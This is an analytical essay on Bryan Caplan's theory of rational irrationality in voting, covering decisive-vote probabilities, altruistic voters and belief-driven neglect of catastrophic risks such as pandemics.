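# Rational irrationality in politics: why voters may hold biased beliefs, and what follows for catastrophic risks

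## Ignorant voters and irrational voters

Rational irrationality is an economic explanation of why people who manage their own affairs sensibly may hold badly mistaken beliefs about politics. For example, a woman compares prices and reads reviews, then buys a foreign car because it is cheaper and more reliable than the domestic model. At the next election she votes for a candidate who promises high tariffs (taxes on imports), because she believes that buying from abroad makes her country poorer. Most economists think that belief is wrong, and she did not act on it when she chose her car. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, describes protectionists of this kind in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) and finds that they rarely apply their theory of trade to their own shopping.

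A woman who reasons carefully about buying a car may reason carelessly about a tariff. Perhaps she knows little about trade because learning more isn't worth the effort. Caplan's explanation is that she likes her belief and holding it does her almost no harm. Both explanations could be true of her, but they predict different mistakes. The remedies differ too, because someone who only lacks facts should welcome them, while someone who likes her belief may not.

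### Two senses of "rational"

Whether a voter's belief counts as irrational depends on the standard. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, writing in the online magazine Quillette (2017), distinguishes two main standards. Epistemic rationality concerns what is true, and means believing what the evidence supports. Instrumental rationality concerns what to do, and means acting so as to get what one most wants, whatever that is. Stanovich adds that the two normally go together, because plans based on a false picture of the world tend to fail. For example, a driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming lorry fails by both standards.

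A belief can be epistemically irrational but instrumentally rational when little that the believer cares about depends on being right. A football supporter who thinks that referees always favour the other side has not weighed the evidence, but the belief gives her something to share with her friends and she loses nothing by holding it. A voter who supports tariffs may be in the same position. Her view of trade is epistemically irrational if she accepted it on evidence that she would reject from a car dealer, but it may still be instrumentally rational if it makes her feel loyal to the workers in her town and does her no harm.

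A false belief does not by itself show that a voter is irrational. Someone can reason well from poor information and end up wrong, or reason badly and be right by luck.

### Downs and the ignorant voter

The older explanation comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) applied an ordinary economic rule to political information: a sensible citizen keeps gathering it as long as the next piece is worth more than the resources, mostly time, needed to get it. Information benefits her by helping her vote for the party that would serve her best. Since one vote almost never decides an election, that benefit is tiny however much she stands to lose under the wrong government, so she stays uninformed. Downs saw this as a highly rational response to life in a large democracy, not as apathy, and explained in a footnote that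 by "rational" he meant "efficient".

Voters pick up some political knowledge without seeking it, through conversation, the radio or a newspaper at the barber's. Downs also noted that people have reason to learn more if they enjoy being informed, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes or lobby the government directly. For everyone else, extra study isn't worth the effort.

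Every citizen can reason this way. All would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but each gets that benefit whether or not she contributes to it. Societies often solve such problems by compulsion, as when they tax everyone to pay for an army. Downs saw no way to do the same with knowledge, because nobody can easily measure how well informed citizens are or agree on how well informed they should be, and the drawbacks of interfering would outweigh the benefits. Civics lessons in school were about the most that any democracy had managed.

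Surveys confirm that many voters know little about politics. Caplan reproduces figures for American adults from a 1996 textbook in encyclopedia entries that accompany his *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*. About 94 per cent knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 52 per cent knew that each state has two senators, 39 per cent could name both of their own, and 28 per cent could name one of their state senators.

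A person who knows she has barely studied a question should be unsure of the answer, and if she has to guess, she should be equally likely to err in either direction. Political beliefs often fit neither description. Caplan's 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, also titled *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of Americans placed foreign aid among the two largest items in the federal budget, while 14 per cent placed Social Security, the state pension system, there. Foreign aid is in fact a minute share of the budget. If respondents had guessed at random, they should have named the two programmes about equally often. Voters can also be more confident than their knowledge warrants. Caplan observes that passionate protectionists can rarely explain comparative advantage, the principle that two countries both gain from trade when each specialises in what it produces relatively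 cheaply. People who have hardly looked into immigration get angry when someone contradicts them about it. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, built his model to account for this combination of low information, systematic bias and high certainty.

The distinction between ignorance and irrationality is less clear than Caplan suggests. In notes for a 2001 course, Caplan (2001) follows economists' convention of calling random error ignorance and systematic error irrationality, which makes any error that leans one way irrational by definition. He concedes that under looser definitions of rationality, ignorance alone is compatible with systematic error. Downs described how this could happen. Persuaders give uninformed voters the facts that help their cause, so a voter who hears only true statements can still end up with a slanted picture. Downs's voters also save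 time by judging parties on their ideologies instead of their policies. Many people who rely on the same shortcut will err in the same direction, even if none of them enjoys holding the mistaken belief.

Caplan argues that ignorant people can protect themselves against persuaders. A used-car buyer who knows less than the seller becomes suspicious, and an ignorant voter could likewise vote against any programme whose quality she cannot judge. He argues that voters seldom do this because they want to believe the programme will work. His argument is suggestive, but it assumes that voters know how little they know.

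Several critics attribute voters' mistaken beliefs to ignorance rather than irrationality. *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), by a critic of Caplan, recalls a 2004 conference in honour of Peter Bauer, a development economist who taught that foreign aid does harm. Economists there wondered why governments went on giving aid, and some proposed that it makes its supporters feel good. The essay instead blames ignorance, since people who have never heard an argument need no motive for failing to accept it. Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, made a similar objection to Downs. He argued that citizens who have never thought about the odds of casting the deciding vote cannot have chosen to stay ignorant because those odds are low. As evidence, he noted that most Americans who decline to register do not say that their vote would make no difference. Friedman and his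 allies call this radical ignorance, meaning that people do not know what they are missing.

In *Reply to My Critics* (2008), Caplan defended Downs with an example about transport. Modern Americans know far more about driving cars than about riding horses, and over the twentieth century their knowledge of driving grew while their knowledge of riding shrank. Pure accident would not produce that pattern, but people responding to the value of knowledge would. The philosopher Adam Gibbons thinks the dispute is largely unnecessary. In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, he argues that people can respond to incentives without noticing, so a citizen may be ignorant because political knowledge has little value, even if she is unaware of her ignorance. That seems right, and it helps Caplan too, since his theory also needs people to respond to incentives without consciously calculating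 them. However, Gibbons's argument does not show that people enjoy their errors.

### Caplan's thesis and its forerunners

Caplan set out the thesis in papers of 2000 and 2001 and made it the centre of his 2007 book. People find some beliefs more pleasant than others, whether or not the beliefs are true. They think carefully when a mistake would do them serious harm, and believe what they like when it would do them little. Because a single vote almost never changes a result, a voter's own mistaken political beliefs do them almost no harm, so voters indulge in them.

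A surgeon might like to think that he operates well when drunk, but acting on that belief would bring ruinous lawsuits. He can vote on the basis of bad economics all his life without harming his practice. In Caplan's account, Downs's citizen tires of looking for the truth, while Caplan's own actively avoids it. Caplan (2000), in *Rational Irrationality*, instead addressed a dispute among economists over whether the mistakes people make in laboratory experiments come from weak incentives. He reduced it to a disagreement about the shape of people's indifference curves, which here join the combinations of wealth and irrationality that a person finds equally good. His 2007 book presents this trade-off as a demand curve for irrationality.

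Some philosophers doubt that voters' irrationality should be called "rational". Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality*, answers an objection by Spencer Paulson that starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if tonight you sincerely intend to drink, tomorrow, a potion that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone and need never drink. Most people conclude that they could not form the intention, since they know they will have no reason to drink tomorrow. Paulson thinks beliefs about policy work the same way. Judging a tariff best already commits a person to having it, so nobody can coherently weigh the pleasure of the judgement apart from the merits of the tariff. Manor replies that a lone voter has no power to enact a tariff, which loosens the tie between her belief and any action, and that people form political beliefs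 by a different process from the one they use elsewhere. The dispute matters more for whether voters should be called rational than for predicting what they will do, since they could think as Caplan describes even if an ideally reasonable person would not.

The ideas behind rational irrationality are older than the term. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942) that the typical citizen "drops down to a lower level of mental performance" on entering politics, and argues in a way he would find infantile in his own business. George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982) developed a formal economic model in which people partly choose their beliefs. For instance, workers in a dangerous trade may prefer to think it safe and then neglect to protect themselves. Caplan credits them when he proposes that people choose how rational to be. Geoffrey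 Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed the theory of expressive voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argue that a citizen votes much as a fan cheers at a match, to take a side, because her vote will almost certainly not change the result.

Caplan says he owes a large debt to Brennan and Lomasky, but he uses tariffs to show how his view differs from theirs. An expressive protectionist may know that tariffs make the country poorer and support them anyway to express patriotism, whereas a rationally irrational protectionist sincerely believes that tariffs make the country richer. Caplan thinks the second kind is far more common, arguing that few protectionists regard their own policy as harmful and that supporting it would stop feeling good if they did.

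### Hard risks

Nearly all of Caplan's evidence concerns economics: trade, immigration, jobs and growth. In the 2006 essay he suspected that the public's errors extend much further, citing research on toxicology and cancer. Whether the theory also covers catastrophes, where the stakes are higher, is a separate question.

A hard risk is a possible catastrophe that is rare or unprecedented, technically complex and shared by everyone, so voters get little feedback before it happens. Examples include a pandemic far deadlier than any in living memory, an abrupt and irreversible shift in the climate, and the loss of human control over very capable AI systems. A tariff raises prices and reduces sales while it is in force, and people can measure those effects. Neglecting a hard risk may have no visible effect for decades. If no catastrophe happens, voters can't tell from that alone whether their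 country prepared well or was lucky.

In one of Caplan's examples, a mad scientist who is sure he is too brilliant to fail releases a virus. If he is immune and nobody catches him, his vanity does him no harm, though millions of people die. Caplan uses the example to separate the harm an error does to the person who makes it from the harm it does to everyone else. Voters can produce a similar gap without anyone meaning harm. Suppose several million voters find it comfortable to believe that a new disease could never get out of hand, and each would lose almost nothing by being wrong alone. Together they may elect governments that let laboratories close and stockpiles expire. If an outbreak then becomes a catastrophe, they suffer along with the people who did not share their belief.

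Voters can enjoy false beliefs that are alarming as well as ones that are comforting. Some people enjoy having a villain to blame, or feeling that they see a disaster others miss, and a public drawn to such beliefs may spend heavily on the wrong danger.

Voters' comfortable beliefs can explain a failure to prevent disaster only if five conditions hold. A wrong belief about the risk must do the individual voter very little harm. Voters must get something from the belief that the truth would not give them. They must reason with a bias towards the belief they want, not merely lack facts, and this bias should shrink when being wrong would harm them more. Their mistakes must lean in the same direction, since otherwise voters who overestimate the risk would offset those who underestimate it. Finally, politicians must act on what voters believe. If any of these conditions fails, the neglect needs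 another explanation, such as ignorance, honest misunderstanding of a difficult subject, or politicians who fail voters with sound beliefs.

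## What a wrong political belief costs the person who holds it

Wrong beliefs can cost people money when they act on them. If oranges sell for 50 cents and a shopper thinks they cost a dollar, she buys too few, and the larger her mistake, the more she loses. Other errors do the person who holds them almost no harm. Caplan's example is someone who accepts Bishop Ussher's claim that the earth began in 4004 BC. He will still get out of bed, drive to work and eat lunch like everyone else. His neighbours may think less of him, but only because he disagrees with them, and a town full of Ussher's followers would treat him the same way for holding the correct belief.

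A voter's mistake about tariffs can be just as cheap for her, but other people suffer from it.

### Private and social cost

Economists call the harm an action does to the person who takes it the private cost, and the harm it does to everyone, including that person, the social cost. Caplan illustrates the difference with air pollution. A driver makes the air she breathes slightly worse, and she might pay a tenth of a cent to be rid of her own fumes, which is her private cost. If 999,999 other people breathe the same air and dislike her fumes just as much, the social cost is $1,000.

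Driving is in her selfish interest. But if all million people drive, each suffers $1,000 worth of bad air and can avoid no more than a tenth of a cent's worth by staying home. Caplan thinks mistaken beliefs work the same way wherever a group decides together. Every member of a hiring committee suffers if it picks the worse candidate, but one member's bad judgment makes that only slightly more likely, and the others bear most of the harm.

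### The chance of a decisive vote times the stakes

An election is a very large committee. Caplan imagines a referendum between two policies, A and B, where A is worth $10,000 more to a certain voter. She wrongly believes that B is better for her and votes for it. Her mistake costs her $10,000 only if her vote is decisive, which requires all the other votes to balance exactly. If p is the chance of that and D is what the right policy is worth to her, she should expect to lose p × D. This is the price of irrationality for a voter. (Breaking a tie is worth only half as much if the comparison is with staying at home, since a coin toss might have settled the tie in her favour anyway. Here the comparison is between a right vote and a wrong one, and the whole of D depends on it.)

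Caplan says that p is "approximately zero" in an election with millions of voters, and that if p is zero, so is p × D. He concludes that a voter in a democracy loses nothing by being irrational, so she believes whatever feels best until she is satisfied, like a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet. That conclusion depends on how small p is and on what it is multiplied by.

### How small the chance is

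Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated p, the chance that one vote decides the election, for the 2008 American presidential race, using state forecasts from the week before. A voter can decide the presidency only if her state is tied and the winner needs its electoral votes, so they multiplied the chance that the state would be necessary by the chance of a tie there if it was. On average, a voter's chance was about 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million.

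If the right policy is worth $10,000 to a voter, the expected cost of voting for the wrong one is a sixtieth of a cent for the average voter and a tenth of a cent for a voter in New Mexico. Even if the right policy were worth a million dollars to her, the average voter's expected cost would be less than two cents.

Voters in safe states are even less likely to cast the deciding vote. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, writes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that 15 to 20 million Californians might vote in a presidential election, but the chance of a tie there is much less than 1 in 20 million. The philosopher Toby Ord adds in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that if California came down to one vote, the Republican would almost certainly have won the presidency without it.

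Some theorists have put the chance of casting the deciding vote so low that no stakes could make up for it. In a 2011 book, the philosopher Jason Brennan supposed that a candidate was worth $33 billion to the public and that each of 122 million voters independently had a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting her. The expected value of a vote for her was then a fraction of a cent with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), Zach Barnett traces that figure to Brennan's treating voters as independent tosses of a slightly biased coin. With 122 million tosses, the result is almost certain to be very close to 50.5 per cent, so a candidate trailing by one point is about as likely to win as a one-in-a-million event is to happen 442 times in a row. Real underdogs win much more often, because polls can be wrong and voters change their minds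 together. Brennan agrees in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020) that the coin-toss estimates must be too low.

Ord derives a minimum for p, the probability that one vote is decisive, from much weaker assumptions. The derivation assumes that n other people vote and that the probabilities of the possible results rise to a single peak and then fall. The peak can lie on only one side of the 50–50 mark. On the other side, the probabilities must rise towards the middle, so an exact tie is at least as likely as any other result there. That side contains about n/2 results, which together have at least the underdog's chance of winning, u. The tie is at least as likely as their average, so p is at least u divided by n/2, or 2u/n. This minimum is 1 in n if the candidates are level and 1 in 5n if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance. Barnett raises it to 10u/n by also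 assuming that favourites who lose usually lose narrowly. In American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 of the 12 favourites who lost came within ten points.

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, doubt that the distribution of likely results has a single hump. Suppose a candidate polls at 52 per cent, and pollsters have either reached a hard-to-poll group properly or missed it. She will probably get about 52 per cent or about 48, and exactly 50 is less likely than either. A late terrorist attack could have a similar effect, as could a religious leader who tells 4 per cent of the electorate how to vote. They think such cases may be common, though they do not show how common. If they are right, p falls below Ord's minimum in some close elections, but their argument does not support the astronomically small figures.

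The possibility of a recount does not make p smaller. Christopher Freiman, a philosopher at West Virginia University, argues in *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) that officials would recount a tied election, that the recount would give a different total, and that the courts would probably decide the result. He is right about this. But if a recount follows any margin under a thousand votes, every vote within that range slightly changes the chance of getting, avoiding or winning a recount, even though no single vote settles the election. A vote's influence is spread across many possible margins, and the total is about the same as if it all came from one.

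These disputes matter little for a selfish voter. *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the odds that one vote decides an election in a competitive district at between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. Even at 1 in 1 million, if the wrong result would cost a voter $10,000, the expected cost of a mistaken vote is one cent. Barnett, who defends voting, agrees that voting would hardly ever be rational for a wholly self-interested person.

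### Voters who care about other people

The main objection to Caplan's claim that voters lose nothing by holding wrong political beliefs is that most people do not vote only for themselves. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan make this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, and Gelman summarises it in a post at Naked Capitalism, *Voting is Rational After All* (2008). As an electorate grows, the chance of casting the decisive vote shrinks roughly in proportion, but the total benefit of the better policy grows in proportion too, because it reaches more people. For a voter who cares about the whole country, the expected benefit of a vote therefore stays about the same whatever the size of the electorate.

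Let B be the total benefit of the right policy to other people, and let a be the weight the voter gives a dollar for them relative to a dollar for herself. Her price becomes p × (D + aB). Suppose the right policy is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, so that B is about $30 billion. If she cares about strangers as much as herself, a is 1, and if p is 1 in 60 million, a wrong vote costs her about $500. If a is 0.01, meaning she would give up $1 to bring strangers $100, it costs her about $5.

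| Chance of a decisive vote | Selfish voter, D = $10,000 | Caring voter, a = 0.01 | Caring voter, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | a tenth of a cent | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 60 million | a sixtieth of a cent | $5 | $500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | a thousandth of a cent | 30 cents | $30 |

The last column is the social cost of one mistaken vote. The weight *a* is the share of that cost the voter counts as her own. The figures are correspondingly larger when the stakes exceed $100 per person, as they do if a policy affects whether everyone survives.

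So Caplan cannot simply round p down to zero. A tiny probability can be ignored only if it isn't multiplied by something large. Barnett quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of many components has such a chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will soon happen.

A voter's concern may not grow in step with the number of people affected. Caplan defines D as what she would be willing to pay for the better policy. At a = 0.01, the formula puts this at $300 million, which almost nobody has or would give. If she would pay at most, say, $10,000 for the country's sake, the price of a wrong belief is back to a sixtieth of a cent. The weight a may also depend on who the others are. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, argues that even voters who mean to be altruistic feel more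 for people they can identify than for "statistical" people, such as the unknown patients whom a drug not yet invented would save.

### Disagreement about which policy is better

Jason Brennan accepts that some votes may be worth a great deal, but points out that if a swing voter in New Mexico can do an expected $50,000 of good, as Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan estimated, she can do as much harm by choosing the wrong candidate. Voters disagree about which candidate that is. Brennan and Freiman developed the point in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*, partly in answer to Barnett. The less sure a voter is that her side is better, the less her vote is worth, and its expected value may be negative.

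In the example above, a caring voter with a = 1 who is 60 per cent sure that A is better should value a vote for A over a vote for B at $100, not $500, because the 40 per cent chance of doing harm offsets most of the expected benefit. At 50 per cent, the vote is worth nothing to her. Freiman adds that candidates' effects spread across the world over decades, and that partisan bias distorts people's comparisons. He accepts that the difference between candidates is sometimes clear, as he thought it was between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), a reply to Brennan from another philosophy blog, objects that although a precise estimate would take a lot of work, so would showing that most people have no good reason to prefer one candidate.

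Brennan and Freiman's argument weakens the case for turning out to vote, but it does not reduce the expected harm of a mistaken vote. The voter who is 50 per cent sure still does $500 of expected harm if she picks wrongly, and she would gain $250 on average by learning the truth before she voted. Her uncertainty gives her more reason to think carefully. Brennan similarly concludes that if individual votes matter, it becomes easier to argue that people who vote have a duty to vote well.

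However, thinking carefully also takes effort. In a post at Econlib, an economics website, Caplan quotes Freiman's comparison of voting to the SAT, the American college entrance test. The test takes a few hours, but doing well on it takes years of preparation, and so does voting well. A gain of $250 would not justify years of study, so even a generous voter may reasonably stay ignorant, much as Downs said. But becoming less certain about tariffs requires no reading, so a generous voter who holds a strong view on little evidence cannot use the effort of study as an excuse.

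### Do voters act as if their votes were worth that much?

People often say that every vote matters, but Caplan doubts that they believe it. If they did, he writes, they would pay a lot to vote, yet poll taxes, which charged citizens for voting, reduced turnout significantly. He guesses that a charge of a couple of hundred dollars would cut American presidential turnout from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

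The argument is evidence against a being close to 1 for most people, but it does not rule out a = 0.01. At average odds in the example above, someone who was sure of her choice and cared about strangers as much as herself would pay up to $250 to vote, half of the $500 because the alternative is staying at home. With a = 0.01, she would pay about $2.50. The historical evidence is also hard to interpret, since a poll tax is the greatest burden for the poor, who may stay away because they cannot afford it. People who vote for free may do so out of duty or because they enjoy taking part, so their turnout does not show that they think a vote is valuable.

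The voter must also notice the expected harm from her vote for it to discourage a wrong belief. Consider a protectionist who cares deeply about her compatriots and is certain that tariffs will enrich them. A vote for tariffs costs the country $500 in expectation, but she thinks a vote against them would do the damage. Her generosity gives her a strong reason to vote, but no reason to reconsider her belief unless she suspects that she may be wrong. Gelman, citing Caplan, notes that people need not perceive the social benefit accurately for it to determine how they vote. Barnett likewise asks whether voting is rational for someone with the beliefs she ought to have, rather than the beliefs voters actually hold, and suggests that his conclusion may be compatible with Caplan's.

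Caplan's claim that the price is zero is therefore nearly exact if the voter considers only her own interests, but too strong if she also cares about others. If she values a stranger's welfare at a hundredth of her own, her total concern grows in proportion to the country's population, and she suspects that she could be mistaken, the belief has a price of a few dollars in an average state and more in a contested one. Whether a few dollars matter depends on how strongly she wants the belief. Caplan describes a biased voter with "near-neoclassical demand for irrationality", who gives up his illusions as soon as they cost him anything noticeable and so looks perfectly rational in a shop. If most voters are like him, a little altruism and a little doubt could be enough to make them objective, but if they are more attached to their beliefs, a few dollars will change very little. Only experiments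 that raise the price can show which is closer to the truth.

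## Why people may want a belief whether or not it is true

In chapter 5 of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Bryan Caplan describes beliefs as goods that people enjoy. How much error a person accepts depends on how much she likes the belief and what she loses by being wrong. A few dollars may change the mind of a voter who is not very attached to her view of tariffs, but not the mind of one who would feel disloyal without it. Caplan treats this difference as economists treat differences in appetite.

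Some economists object that nobody can observe a taste for beliefs. Caplan answers with his own case. He likes to think he is right, and finding out he is wrong bothers him even when he loses no money by it. He also treats what other people say as evidence. The economist Gary Becker scoffed over dinner that you can't believe what people say, but Caplan noticed that Becker still listened to the waiter describe the specials. Whittaker Chambers, an American who spied for the Soviet Union and later turned against it, wrote that he broke with Communism "slowly, reluctantly, in agony". The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, described his periods of recovery as "enforced rationality".

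Caplan also infers from some odd mistakes that people want to believe them. Misleading coincidences could convince a man that he is Napoleon, but Caplan finds it suspicious that deluded people never think they are Napoleon's dishwasher.

Chambers's agony is good evidence that people care about some beliefs for reasons other than truth, but poor evidence about how much they care, or why. He lost his comrades and his life's purpose along with his creed, so we can't tell how much of the agony came from the change of belief itself.

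### The demand for irrationality

Caplan measures a person's irrationality by how far her belief is from the unbiased estimate, which is what she would conclude if she had no favourite answer. The price of irrationality is the wealth she gives up by moving one unit further from that estimate. As with oranges, people consume less irrationality as its price rises, but economic theory does not determine how quickly their consumption falls.

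Suppose the best evidence implies that a tariff would make the average household $500 a year poorer. Let one unit of irrationality be a belief that is $100 rosier than the evidence supports. A voter who consumes five units thinks the tariff would do no harm, and a voter who consumes ten thinks it would make households $500 richer. These invented figures give the number of units that three voters would consume at different prices:

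| Price of each unit | Ana | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 cents | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| $1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ana wants no irrationality, even when it is free. Caplan calls this neoclassical demand, because most economists assume it by default. Bea has near-neoclassical demand. She believes the tariff will enrich her country as long as the belief costs her nothing, but she would give up nearly all of this irrationality if it cost her ten cents a unit. Cleo would give up $400 to keep believing that the tariff costs households only $100.

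Bea and Cleo both stop at ten units when the price is zero. Economists call this the satiation point, beyond which a rosier belief would give them no more pleasure. We could not tell Bea from Cleo by watching them only in elections, or Bea from Ana by watching them only in shops, where a mistaken belief about foreign goods costs money.

A voter who gives strangers a hundredth of the weight she gives herself might expect to lose $5 by voting the wrong way. Spread over ten units of error, that is 50 cents each, enough to make Bea almost objective but too little to affect Cleo. In a real referendum, however, the loss does not rise evenly with error. A voter who thinks the tariff costs $100 votes against it, just as she would if she knew it cost $500. Her first four units of error therefore cost her nothing, and the whole loss comes at the point where she would change sides. Even a generous and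 cautious voter loses nothing by holding a flattering belief if it is too mild to change her vote.

Caplan finds near-neoclassical demand useful because it departs little from standard economic assumptions, yet explains how the same people can shop sensibly and vote foolishly. A writer in The American Prospect agrees with him about voters but not about shoppers, citing how little people save and evidence from behavioural economics, which studies how real choices depart from rational ones. If that is right, people may be biased when they shop too, either because they are as attached to their errors as Cleo is or because they make mistakes they don't enjoy.

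Caplan's argument allows for shoppers who make mistakes. When the economist Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason, attributed to him the view that irrationality disappears when the stakes are high, Caplan replied that he only claimed people make more and larger mistakes when little is at stake. He conceded that high stakes can make people think worse in the short run, as when a student panics in an important exam, but argued that over a longer period high stakes lead people to study.

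The model also implies that one person can switch between contradictory views as the personal consequences of being wrong change. Caplan's example is his own students, who get angry when he tells them that pushing wages too high causes unemployment, but do not ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs. He concludes that they accept the economics once their own future depends on it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student can see that no employer will pay her a million dollars and still doubt that a modest rise in the minimum wage would destroy jobs. It would be better evidence if the same student gave different answers to the same question as the consequences for her changed.

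### Rationality on standby

Taken literally, the model seems to require a bizarre mental process, in which a voter discovers the truth, compares the pleasure of error with its cost, and then deletes the truth from her mind. Caplan thinks this is less far-fetched than it sounds. George Orwell imagined something similar in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose party members practise "doublethink" by altering their own memories and then forgetting that they have done so. But Caplan also offers a milder version in five steps, which people mostly take without noticing, much as a driver finds her keys and unlocks the car without thinking about each movement:

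1. On subjects where she has no favourite answer, a person reasons rationally.
2. On subjects where she has one, she stays alert for questions on which a mistake would cost her a lot.
3. If a mistake would cost her little, she believes whatever feels best.
4. If it would cost her a lot, she becomes stricter with herself and tries to be more objective.
5. She balances the distress of losing her illusions against the cost of keeping them.

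In this version, voters don't have to know the truth and reject it. The voter keeps her ability to reason carefully on "standby" and uses it when error becomes dangerous. The account depends mostly on this second step, because she has to sense that a mistake would be serious before she knows whether she is making one. That is easy when a builder hands her a contract to sign, but much harder when the danger is slow, unfamiliar or years away.

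Caplan uses Joseph Stalin as an example. Marxist philosophers rejected genetics as a bourgeois invention and condemned relativity and quantum mechanics for contradicting Lenin's materialism. Stalin enforced the doctrine in biology by backing Trofim Lysenko, a quack who denied genetics, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. Soviet farming suffered, and Lysenko's ideas later contributed to the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

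Stalin treated physics differently because he wanted an atomic bomb. When Lavrentiy Beria, the political head of the bomb project, asked its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, whether the new physics was anti-materialist, Kurchatov answered that rejecting the physics would mean rejecting the bomb. A conference planned as the start of a purge of physicists was abruptly cancelled, and Caplan thinks only Stalin could have ordered this. Stalin also set aside other parts of his creed for the bomb project. He usually blamed economic failures on saboteurs, but he gave this project vast resources and rewarded its leading scientists with pay rises, cars and country houses.

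Caplan interprets Stalin as a sincere Marxist who became more objective when dogma threatened his power. Hunger in the countryside did not threaten it, so he could be wrong about wheat and still keep power. The history fits this interpretation, but it shows what Stalin did rather than what he thought. A ruler who had no opinion about quantum mechanics, or who privately despised Marxist philosophy, would also have protected the people building his bomb. Caplan admits that a series of examples cannot prove him right.

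Suppose someone insists that poverty in poor countries is sure to get worse over the next ten years, and a listener offers to bet on it at ten-to-one odds. Most people back away. Caplan doubts that they were all lying. He thinks the offer draws their attention to the money they could lose and to how little they had examined the claim, so many of them quietly become less sure.

A speaker may refuse to bet on their own prediction even if their belief is unbiased. The challenger may know something the speaker doesn't, the sum may be too large, or the speaker may dislike gambling. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind unless the speaker also describes the future differently afterwards.

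### What the reward might be

A congenial belief is one that a person would like to be true or likes to be seen holding. Caplan mostly means beliefs that are pleasant to hold. Even on a desert island, he writes, some beliefs would make us feel better about ourselves. He quotes the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, who observed that Christians, Buddhists, Muslims and radical socialists all have teachings that let them think well of themselves and badly of everyone else. Protectionism can do the same for people who dislike the results of trade, since they can blame foreign cheating.

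The philosopher Michael Huemer observes in *Why people are irrational about politics* that political disagreements are unusually common, heated and lasting. Geologists and algebraists also disagree, but less often and less stubbornly. He thinks that neither the difficulty of politics, nor a lack of information, nor differences in values explains much of this unless people are also irrational. In his account, people want beliefs that support their self-image, but also beliefs that serve their interests, help them fit in with a group, and agree with what they have believed before.

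Huemer points out that people are confident in their political beliefs and seldom change them after a discussion. Their beliefs also vary with race, sex and occupation, and beliefs with no logical connection often go together. Ignorance can explain some of this, since a voter who gets all her opinions from one newspaper will share its views on unrelated issues, but it cannot so easily explain her confidence.

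In George Akerlof and William Dickens's model, workers in a dangerous trade prefer to think it is safe because this relieves their fear. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) develop the idea into a general model in *Mindful Economics*. People feel pleasure or distress when they think about their future, which economists call anticipatory utility. In the general model, a person receives news, forms a belief, lives with it and acts on it, and finally learns what happens. If she accepts bad news, she makes better decisions but lives with the dread. If she denies it, she feels better until she suffers the consequences of her mistakes.

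A voter might choose to deny a risk that a homeowner would acknowledge. Suppose a woman's house has a 10 per cent chance of a flood that would cost her $100,000, an expected loss of $10,000, and each dollar of expected loss causes her five cents' worth of worry. Believing the truth then causes her $500 worth of worry. If it also leads her to buy flood defences that leave her $4,000 better off, the truth is worth believing. But suppose only the government can build the defences, and she can influence it only through a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. If she counts only her own losses, the benefit of believing the truth is now less than a hundredth of a cent, but it still causes her $500 worth of worry.

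Let q be the chance of the disaster and L the loss it would cause her. Let s be the worry that each dollar of expected loss causes, b the value of protection, and p the chance that her own decision settles whether she gets it. Denial leaves her better off when s × q × L is greater than p × b. A homeowner who buys her own defences has a p of 1. A voter's p is tiny, so a larger disaster greatly increases the worry she avoids through denial but barely increases the expected benefit she gives up. If relief from fear is the main reward for denial, we would expect voters to be most tempted to deny the dangers that frighten them most and that they can do least about. We would also expect people to avoid even free information. Bénabou and Tirole report that many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refuse a test even when it is free, accurate and anonymous.

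The wish to avoid fear cannot explain why people adopt frightening beliefs. Caplan argues that the public is too pessimistic about the economy, but a voter who wanted to avoid worry would be too optimistic. Pessimism may be rewarding for other reasons, such as making people feel wise or giving them someone to blame.

The reward for holding a belief may instead come from other people. *The Point of Political Belief*, by Hannon and de Ridder, argues that social bonding is a primary function of political beliefs. It draws on the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason when evidence threatens their membership of a group, and on the philosopher Dan Williams. Williams distinguishes beliefs that help us find our way in the world from "socially adaptive" beliefs, which bring benefits such as acceptance and status.

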